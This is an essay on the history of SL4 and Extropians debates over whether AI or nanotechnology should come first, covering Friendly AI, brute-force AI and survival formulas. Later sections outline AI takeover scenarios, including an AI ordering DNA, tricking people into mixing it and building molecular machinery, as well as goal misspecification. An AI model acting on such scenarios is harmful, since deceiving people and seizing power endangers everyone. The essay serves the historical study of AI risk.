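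On 6 March 2001 James Rogers told another SL4 member that computing power hardly limits advanced weapons, since the newest targeting systems ran on old, slow processors. He said the limits were the strength, hardness and heat resistance of materials. Rogers did not mention nanotechnology, but his post bears on the question of jets. If he was right, better materials would change warfare more than better computers would, which supports Yudkowsky's worry about diamond.

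### Molecular computers and brute-force AI

Nanotechnology might also decide the race by making AI easy. A computer with molecular parts could be enormously faster than an ordinary one, and programmers could use brute force, relying on that speed instead of insight into how minds work. Yudkowsky's example in the plan was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov by examining far more moves. Yudkowsky believed it examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, though Deep Blue's real figure was nearer 200 million. A seed AI that searched stupidly but very widely might improve itself until it reached human intelligence. He was not sure this would work, but thought human evolution made it worth trying.

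On 15 March 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list how much computing power he would need. The minimum was 10^17 operations a second, his earlier estimate for a human brain. He wanted about 10^21 for a brute-force approach, equivalent to a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. He said he could evolve a population of AIs with 10^24. He asked that the machines go to Douglas Hofstadter, Douglas Lenat, Hans Moravec and himself, under licence if governments insisted on regulation.

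At this stage, brute-force AI was something to hope for. The plan calls designing such an AI in advance the "single most effective strategy" in case nanotechnology came first, since the team could run it as soon as powerful enough computers existed. In July 2000 Yudkowsky worried that governments would classify the computers and keep them from AI researchers, or that the computers would arrive before anyone had the code ready. Bradbury thought classification unlikely. He expected laboratory prototypes of molecular computers within three to eight years, which would not require assemblers. If so, brute-force AI might become possible before nanoweapons did, and AI could still be built first.

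By January 2001 Yudkowsky was describing the same possibility as a threat. He wrote on the Extropians list that with nanocomputers it would take "no subtlety, no knowledge, no wisdom to create AI", and that anyone who owned one could do it. Michael Wilson gave the same warning on SL4 in 2004, when he wrote of "hopeful fools".

Brute force could be a rescue or a disaster, depending mainly on who has the computers and how well they can control what they make. Evolving a population of AIs is an especially poor way to choose an AI's goals, because selection rewards whatever succeeds. In October 2000 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, assured the Extropians list that the institute had no plans "at this point" to use evolutionary programming. The danger of poorly controlled AI is a second reason to build AI first, since careful builders need to finish before careless ones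 get the hardware. But it also means that nanotechnology could kill people through AI, so the plan's two dangers are linked.

### The survival formula

The January 2001 post was a reply to John Marlow, who wanted nanotechnology, although he thought it the biggest risk of all, and did not want AI. In answering him Yudkowsky reduced the argument to one multiplication. Friendly AI is his term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to remain so as it grows more capable, and the formula reads:

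chance of survival = chance that AI comes first × chance that Friendly AI is possible × chance that the first builders succeed in making it Friendly

He gave no numbers for these chances. Suppose, for illustration, that the three are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20. If the builders hurry, they might raise the first chance to 0.7 but make more mistakes, lowering the last to 0.3. The chance of survival then falls to 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.17, even though the builders are more likely to win the race. With these numbers, hurrying improves the chance of survival only if the last chance stays above about 0.36.

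The formula therefore doesn't support building AI as fast as possible regardless of the consequences, although the plan's talk of outracing nanotechnology can suggest otherwise. Yudkowsky knew the last factor was a problem. In September 2000 he said he was "not screamingly enthusiastic" about trusting the competence of whoever built the first AI. He thought coercion would make things worse, so all he could do was publish what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

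In *Military Friendly AI*, an SL4 post of 27 June, Yudkowsky (2002) describes one way the first builders of AI could fail. He saw no reason why fighting should corrupt a young Friendly AI, and thought that one that had fought in an unjust war should grow up, say "Oops" and get over it. He thought the danger came from the commanders. If the AI refused to fight on moral grounds, its makers ought to celebrate, but officers who had ordered a weapon would probably treat the refusal as a fault and have the programmers correct it, which would cripple the AI's moral growth. He added that a commercial customer could do the same damage.

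The formula gives humanity no chance if nanotechnology comes first, and Yudkowsky meant it, at least in the heat of the argument: "If nanotech, we're screwed." But the plan has a chapter on what to do in that case. Besides the brute-force AI, it proposes launching self-sufficient space stations before military nanotechnology exists and placing them out of the line of fire, so that some people survive to build an AI later. Yudkowsky also considered attaching molecular devices to neurons to make somebody clever enough to save the situation, but conceded that weapons would probably be ready before devices safe enough for the brain. He suggested storing AI research where it would survive a nuclear war, perhaps in Australia, because he did not expect such a war to kill everyone.

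If these measures have any chance of working, the formula needs another term, which is the chance that nanotechnology comes first times the chance of surviving it. With an invented value of 0.2 for the chance of survival, the careful builders' total rises from 0.20 to 0.30, while the hasty builders' total rises only to about 0.23. Haste now looks worse than before, because part of its benefit is avoiding a disaster that people might have survived anyway.

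### The argument from order

In another argument, Yudkowsky told Marlow that it made no difference which risk was larger, because success with Friendly AI would make nanotechnology easier to handle, while success with nanotechnology would not help with AI.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the same case more carefully in *Existential Risks* (2002). He accepted that superintelligence has its own dangers, but wrote that "we will have to face" them "at some point no matter what". A superintelligence that arrived early could advise on policy. It could also speed up nanotechnology as a whole, and so shorten the dangerous period between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence".

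Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI carries an 80% risk of extinction and nanotechnology a 20% risk, and that a friendly superintelligence would cut the nanotechnology risk to 2%. If AI comes first, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.2 × 0.98, or about 0.20. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. AI should therefore come first, even though it is four times as dangerous. But this assumes that AI is just as risky when it comes later. If the extra years let researchers reduce its risk from 80% to 60%, the chance of survival with nanotechnology first rises to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and nanotechnology should come first.

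Eugene Leitl was asking for those extra years when he wrote that people should "just hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky answered him on the Extropians list on 30 April 2001. He argued that refusing every existential risk, meaning any risk of extinction or permanent ruin, could lead someone to prefer a 1% chance of complete safety and a 99% chance of a 60% risk to a certain risk of 20%. The first option is worse because its total risk is 59.4%, but that result depends on the 1% chance of safety. With the other figures unchanged, delay would be the better choice if it had more than a two-thirds chance of bringing complete safety. Yudkowsky expected an attempt to give up the technology to drive it into the hands of "rogue factions" working in secret, and he told Leitl to explain in equal detail why slowing down would reduce the risk. That was a fair demand, though one obvious reason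 is that delay would give people more time to learn how to make an AI Friendly.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky also differed on how a superintelligence would help. Bostrom thought it would shorten the period of danger, which assumes that defences eventually catch up. In August 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that military goo would appear three months after nanotechnology arrived and shields against ordinary grey goo after a year, but that there would "never be shields against military goo". If he was right, speeding up both weapons and defences would only make an attack come sooner, so a superintelligence would have to stop people from making the weapons at all.

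Bradbury objected to this in September 2001. Even if a friendly "SysOp", a superintelligence, prevented anyone within its system from doing harm, he said, somebody outside the system could still invent a mindless replicator. Yudkowsky answered that "Friendly does not mean cute" and that being Friendly would not make a superintelligence any worse at fighting invaders. His reply shows that a benevolent superintelligence would defend people as well as a hostile one could defend itself, but not that either would win.

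### Members who ranked the dangers differently

Den Otter rejected the ranking. In his reply of 25 March 1999 he called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and compared a war between superintelligences and humans to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". He argued that people could trick goo, avoid it or escape to Mars, but that none of this would work against a superintelligence hunting them. He wanted to delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he could become superintelligent himself.

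In August Yudkowsky replied that it made little difference whether something vaporised the Earth or toasted it to charcoal, and that an AI, unlike a nanoweapon, "can have a conscience". This answers den Otter's point about how bad each disaster would be, since humanity would be extinct either way, but it does not settle how likely an AI is to have a conscience. Yudkowsky hoped that self-improving AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it so quickly that nobody would have time to misuse it, but he conceded that perhaps he did not worry enough about "AI abuse".

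Other members doubted that one could separate the two technologies well enough to rank them. In January 1999 a member who was evidently Dan Clemmensen, author of a 1996 essay on the Singularity, asked on the Extropians list why anyone who believed that nanotechnology would lead to superintelligence bothered to discuss attack and defence. By March 2002 he was warning that nanotechnology and some biotechnology might be "beyond practical human control" without a superintelligence (quoted in Bradbury, 2002, *non-SI technothreats*). Bradbury disagreed, and thought that asteroids, earthquakes and volcanoes were much further beyond human control.

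A month earlier Hal Finney had named nanotechnology, runaway AI and biological disasters as the most likely causes of extinction within a century, and said he was "not sure how to rank their likelihood". Brian Atkins referred him to Bostrom's paper. SL4 members still disagreed about which technology should come first in October 2004, when Wilson was arguing with a member who wanted molecular nanotechnology first. Wilson had earlier wanted AI first because he thought nanoweapons would destroy the world before anyone could build an AI. His reason now was that he feared the AI people would build with nanocomputers.

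## How AI became the main danger

Wilson turned his attention from nanotechnology to AI, and he also came to see AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe. Other members could make the first change without the second and still expect AI to save people. Yudkowsky had turned his attention to AI before SL4 opened, but in January 1999, when he was already planning to build an AI, he told the Extropians list that the "most probable kill" was grey goo or a nuclear war over nanotechnology.

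Fear of intelligent machines was much older than SL4. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk includes the 1921 Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill everyone on Earth except one man. It also includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which machines built to protect people take over their lives and lobotomise anyone who resists. On the Extropians list, den Otter had ranked superintelligence above nanotechnology as a danger almost a year before SL4 began. Some SL4 members, including the list's founder, came to take the danger of AI much more seriously.

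### *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design document that the Singularity Institute published in June 2001, is the fullest statement of the founder's early position. It describes how to build an AI that would stay benevolent while redesigning itself. In an endorsement, Drexler credited the institute with starting to fill one of the largest gaps in people's idea of the future.

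Yudkowsky accepted that a failed AI could end the human race. He cited a list in which Bostrom ranked eleven sudden extinction disasters by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Yudkowsky thought AI was "intrinsically safer than nanotechnology", but he had told Marlow that he considered the comparison irrelevant. On the Extropians list early that year, he had given a more personal reason for thinking AI less risky: "I think I know how to build a Friendly AI."

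Yudkowsky was so confident that he expected even a reckless project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done". He considered a sceptic's story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it kills everyone by turning the whole Solar System into computers to solve it. He replied that the story is alarming only because every listener recognises the result as unfriendly. An AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might not need any special restrictions. But it would also have to care about the judgement, and much of the document is an attempt to design an AI that would.

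In the chapter on policy, Yudkowsky gave a reason to fear AI even if nobody ever builds an assembler. Faster computers let programmers create an AI with less insight and more brute force, but making it Friendly takes as much insight as ever. He thought that anyone clever enough to build an AI on the computers of 2001 would probably be clever enough to make it Friendly too. Eventually, though, people would be able to build minds that they did not know how to make safe. With a computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, somebody might even create an AI by accident.

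Nanocomputers would bring that day closer, but so would ordinary progress in chips. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible, and that putting off the research would not make it easier. The second conclusion doesn't follow if the research can continue during a delay, because ten more years of thought might help people understand Friendliness even if faster computers don't.

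He also saw that competition could increase the danger. With enough computing power, programmers could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Most of their effort would then go into Friendliness, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

### What SL4 members were arguing about

Measuring how much of SL4's traffic moved from nanotechnology to AI would require a monthly count of subject lines. The selected posts can only show that someone made a particular argument at a particular time.

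On 12 March 2000, five weeks after the list opened, a member forwarded a *Washington Post* report on Joy's forthcoming essay. In it Joy warned of "something like extinction" within two generations and treated intelligent robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering as parts of one problem. Greg A, chief executive of Fact Technologies, replied on 2 April with a proposal for "social automation", which would reinforce human social traits and spread only through voluntary commerce. His working example was a telephone service about as competent as a high-school intern. Neither he nor the member who forwarded the report singled out AI as the main threat.

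By that autumn, people were worried about AI projects in their own right. On 1 October Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist with his own AI project, posted to an SL4 thread titled "Ben what are your views and concerns". Atkins copied the message to the Extropians list the next day and told a critic of the Singularity Institute that it would give him "severe indigestion". The Extropians were then arguing bitterly about AI under the heading "Eugene's nuclear threat", and Yudkowsky had asked for "no more talk of nuclear threats". Some people outside SL4 were evidently at least as alarmed about AI as anyone on it.

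In "Military Friendly AI", his SL4 post of June 2002, Yudkowsky discussed weapons and war entirely in terms of AI. He saw a danger that commanders might cripple a Friendly AI's moral growth. If two armies used copies of the same AI and the copies could talk to each other, he strongly suspected that at least one would stop fighting. In 1999 and 2000, he had written about future war mainly in terms of goo, diamond aircraft and pre-emptive strikes. The thread was about military AI, so the post does not show that he had stopped worrying about those, but it does show that he considered a flawed AI dangerous even without nanotechnology.

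The clearest reversal on SL4 is Wilson's, in October 2004. By 2006 the argument was about how an AI might go wrong. In June of that year Yudkowsky circulated a draft paper on AI and existential risk, in which he criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to build superintelligent machines that recognised and valued expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiles. In this example the molecular machinery works perfectly, and the disaster comes from the AI's goal.

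Hibbard answered on SL4 that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. Yudkowsky thought the problem applied to any system trained on examples and rewards, and complained that Hibbard could always appeal to a different algorithm that "in some unspecified way" avoided it. Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky was "not demonstrating a general problem". Hibbard was right that one imagined failure does not prove that every such design will fail. But better recognition would not fix the problem, because a machine that can tell a picture from a person can still prefer the picture if its training has taught it to value the wrong one.

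By 2008 nanotechnology had become marginal to the Singularity Institute's public events. *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration* (Fox, 2008), sent to SL4 on 2 September, contains the press release for the institute's conference. The release lists 21 speakers and mentions nanotechnology only once, in the name of one of the 15 partners, the Foresight Nanotech Institute (as Foresight then called itself). The Singularity Institute described itself as studying "the benefits and risks" of advanced AI, whereas its stated purpose in 2000 had been to create such an AI.

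Yudkowsky's blog posts from the same year show his own change of mind most clearly. In September he wrote about realising that his early plans, had they worked, could have killed everyone. In December, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, he called Friendly AI "technically difficult" and said it required an extraordinary effort on several levels. He said that testing could not guarantee that an AI had acquired the right values, and that "a single misstep could be fatal". In 2001 he had already said that Friendliness might take great depth of understanding, but he no longer thought he had most of that understanding. Building an AI quickly can look like a sensible answer to nanotechnology if making it safe takes a small part of the project's effort, but the same haste is likely to be fatal if safety is very hard and nobody knows how to achieve it.

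### Nanotechnology policy outside SL4

While Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI, Phoenix and Mike Treder were running the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation devoted to the dangers of nanotechnology. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), they proposed confining molecular manufacturing to fairly large, self-contained factories under central control. They argued that people could use such a factory widely because the machine itself "would pose no inherent danger". The controls would let an owner print household goods but not weapons.

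This was a more conventional kind of policy than anything available for AI. *Creating Friendly AI* contrasts the two using Foresight Institute guidelines, which recommended that a self-copying device encrypt its own blueprint so that any copying error would scramble the whole thing. Yudkowsky thought an inspector could check this fairly easily. But he did not think anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, because people who did not understand the idea would write something that merely looked right. He also rejected Joy's relinquishment. He wanted to see humanity give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, before he would believe it could give up computing.

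Michael Anissimov, a writer on the Singularity who later worked for the institute, thought the centre had left out the most important danger. *More Dangers from Molecular Nanotechnology* (Anissimov, 2004) added ten entries to the centre's published list, including microbes enhanced with nanomachines, volcanoes set off by deep mining, and the ruin of many religions. One entry uses Bradbury's estimate that the planet can tolerate about 10^15 watts of waste heat from nanorobots. Shared among ten billion people, this allows each person 100,000 watts, enough to run about ten kilograms of nanorobots. Grey goo appears only as a nuisance in space, where it might eat asteroids and damage structures.

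Anissimov's last entry is an AI that eliminates humanity "as a side effect of accomplishing its goals". He used the same figure as Yudkowsky for the computing power of a human brain, and expected that even a primitive nanocomputer could match it while fitting in a shirt pocket and using ten watts. A building-sized machine using 100 gigawatts could match the whole human race. He expected programmers to use this power to search blindly through possible AI designs, and the first one that worked would probably not be benevolent.

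He complained that the centre "largely ignores the issue of superintelligence", although Phoenix had listed self-improving AI among the subjects for study. He also doubted that factory restrictions would hold once somebody used nanotechnology to make criminals smarter than the designers. This is a serious objection to relying on the restrictions forever, but they might still be useful until then. If they kept powerful computers away from careless programmers, they might postpone the disaster he feared.

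His remedy was "true superintelligence, nothing less", from a carefully specified seed AI. He saw AI as both the worst danger on his list and the only cure for the others. Wilson held a similar position in June 2004. This shows that people could still look to AI for rescue after they came to see it as the threat, and fearing a bad AI gave them another reason to want a good one first.

### Nanotechnology as a tool for superintelligence

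Nanotechnology then took on a new role in the argument, as something an AI might invent and use. *Creating Friendly AI* had already described a benevolent AI inventing it. Proteins are chains that fold into working shapes, and an AI that could predict the folding could design molecular machines on a computer. Yudkowsky noted that commercial laboratories already made DNA to order and produced protein from it. He therefore thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could have nanotechnology about as soon as the laboratories could fill its orders.

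In the published version of his 2006 paper, he imagined how a dangerous AI might do the same. Starting with only an internet connection, the AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories, then pays somebody to mix the vials that arrive or tricks them into doing it. The proteins form crude machinery that takes instructions, perhaps from a loudspeaker beside the beaker, and builds better machinery.

Yudkowsky's November 2008 essay "Total Nano Domination" explains why intelligence would matter so much. It was part of a debate about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. The debate was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky first considered nanotechnology without AI. A group whose factories could make their own parts and solar cells would hardly need to trade with anyone, so it could keep its improvements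 to itself and build on them. If a hundred groups were racing and one got self-copying machines a week early, it might seem able to take over the world.

He gave two reasons why nanotechnology might not give one country a sudden advantage. First, machines would be able to make half of their own parts, then 90%, before they could make all of them, so the leader's rivals would have machines nearly as good. Second, even with billions of copies, somebody would still have to design the weapons and get them to work. He thought Drexler had been too optimistic about debugging, because Drexler assumed that broken parts would fail at once and do no other harm. Yudkowsky was now willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving any country such an advantage, but he was still not confident that society would survive the prospect of it.

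He then considered what would happen if one country learned to run uploaded researchers on computers a day before its rivals. With molecular manufacturing, it could quickly build more computers, run more researchers and use them to improve the process, so a one-day lead might be decisive. Design work had been the bottleneck, and a country that could multiply its researchers could remove it. A superintelligence would have the same advantage without needing to scan anyone's brain.

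Hanson replied with the essay "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means economic self-sufficiency). He thought futurists habitually underestimated how much every modern producer depends on others. A self-sufficient factory would need to automate quality control, waste handling and recovery from errors, which would take AI far beyond any that existed. In a second reply, "Total Tech Wars", he warned that people who expect the leader in a technology to take everything may start the war they fear. His argument about self-sufficiency is strong against a small group of humans with a nanofactory. It is weaker against a superintelligence, because that scenario already assumes the advanced AI such a factory would need.

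### Chemical objections and later views

By 2022 Yudkowsky was describing a version in which the protein machinery builds "diamondoid bacteria". These would live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. The review *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* criticises the name because it sounds like an established scientific term but isn't one. In the actual field, diamondoid mechanosynthesis, researchers try to build diamond-like structures by pressing molecules into place. They have not produced anything resembling a bacterium.

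The deeper objection is that even a superintelligence may not be able to develop nanotechnology by thought alone. The most trusted methods of calculating how molecules react take about 128 (2^7) times as long when the number of electrons doubles, and faster methods make errors that can ruin a design. A superintelligence might therefore have to build things, see them fail and try again, which would take time and laboratory work that somebody might notice. AlphaFold, an AI system from DeepMind, offers a partial test. In 2020 it learned to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them, but nanotechnology did not soon follow. AlphaFold is not a general intelligence, so this does not refute Yudkowsky, but it suggests that solving protein folding was a smaller part of developing nanotechnology than he had implied in 2001.

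The LessWrong post *For FAI* questions whether nanotechnology helps the case for AI risk. The writer compares building molecular machines to making Lego models by shaking the box blindfolded, and considers nanotechnology less probable than superhuman AI. A story that needs both cannot be more likely than one that needs only AI, even if the extra detail makes it more vivid. People who find the nanotechnology absurd may also dismiss the rest of the argument.

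The usual answer to the chemists' objections is that an AI would be dangerous even without nanotechnology. It might use engineered germs or persuade people to act for it. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that new material powers were "probably not truly necessary" to a mind beyond the human level, and he regarded nanotechnology as a lower bound on what such a mind could do. But without nanotechnology, an AI would probably need human workers and industry for longer, which makes a sudden attack from a single laboratory less plausible. The objections therefore bear more on how quickly an AI could win and how much warning people might get than on whether it would be dangerous.

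Yudkowsky still uses nanotechnology as an example of what a smarter-than-human AI might invent. He and Nate Soares do so in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the danger from AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the next century's inventions, but point out that scientists have foreseen some technologies long before anyone could build them.

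Some people continue to study nanotechnology as a danger in its own right. In notes of an August 2014 conversation with Phoenix, GiveWell (2014) distinguished today's nanotechnology, whose accidents are probably not catastrophic, from the programmable factories that might come later. In its own assessment, GiveWell worried mainly that such factories would let people make new weapons cheaply from a very small industrial base. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists nanotechnology with bioweapons and drone swarms among the things that rapid progress in AI might bring. In 1999, by contrast, Yudkowsky had wanted AI to arrive in time to save people from nanotechnology.

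The Foresight Institute has shifted less towards AI. It now funds work on AI safety but has kept its nanotechnology programme. Around the time of a Singularity Summit in New York, a post on its blog recalled Isaac Asimov's complaint about the "Frankenstein Complex", his name for the fear that robots will take over, and his use of fiction to show that people could build safe ones.
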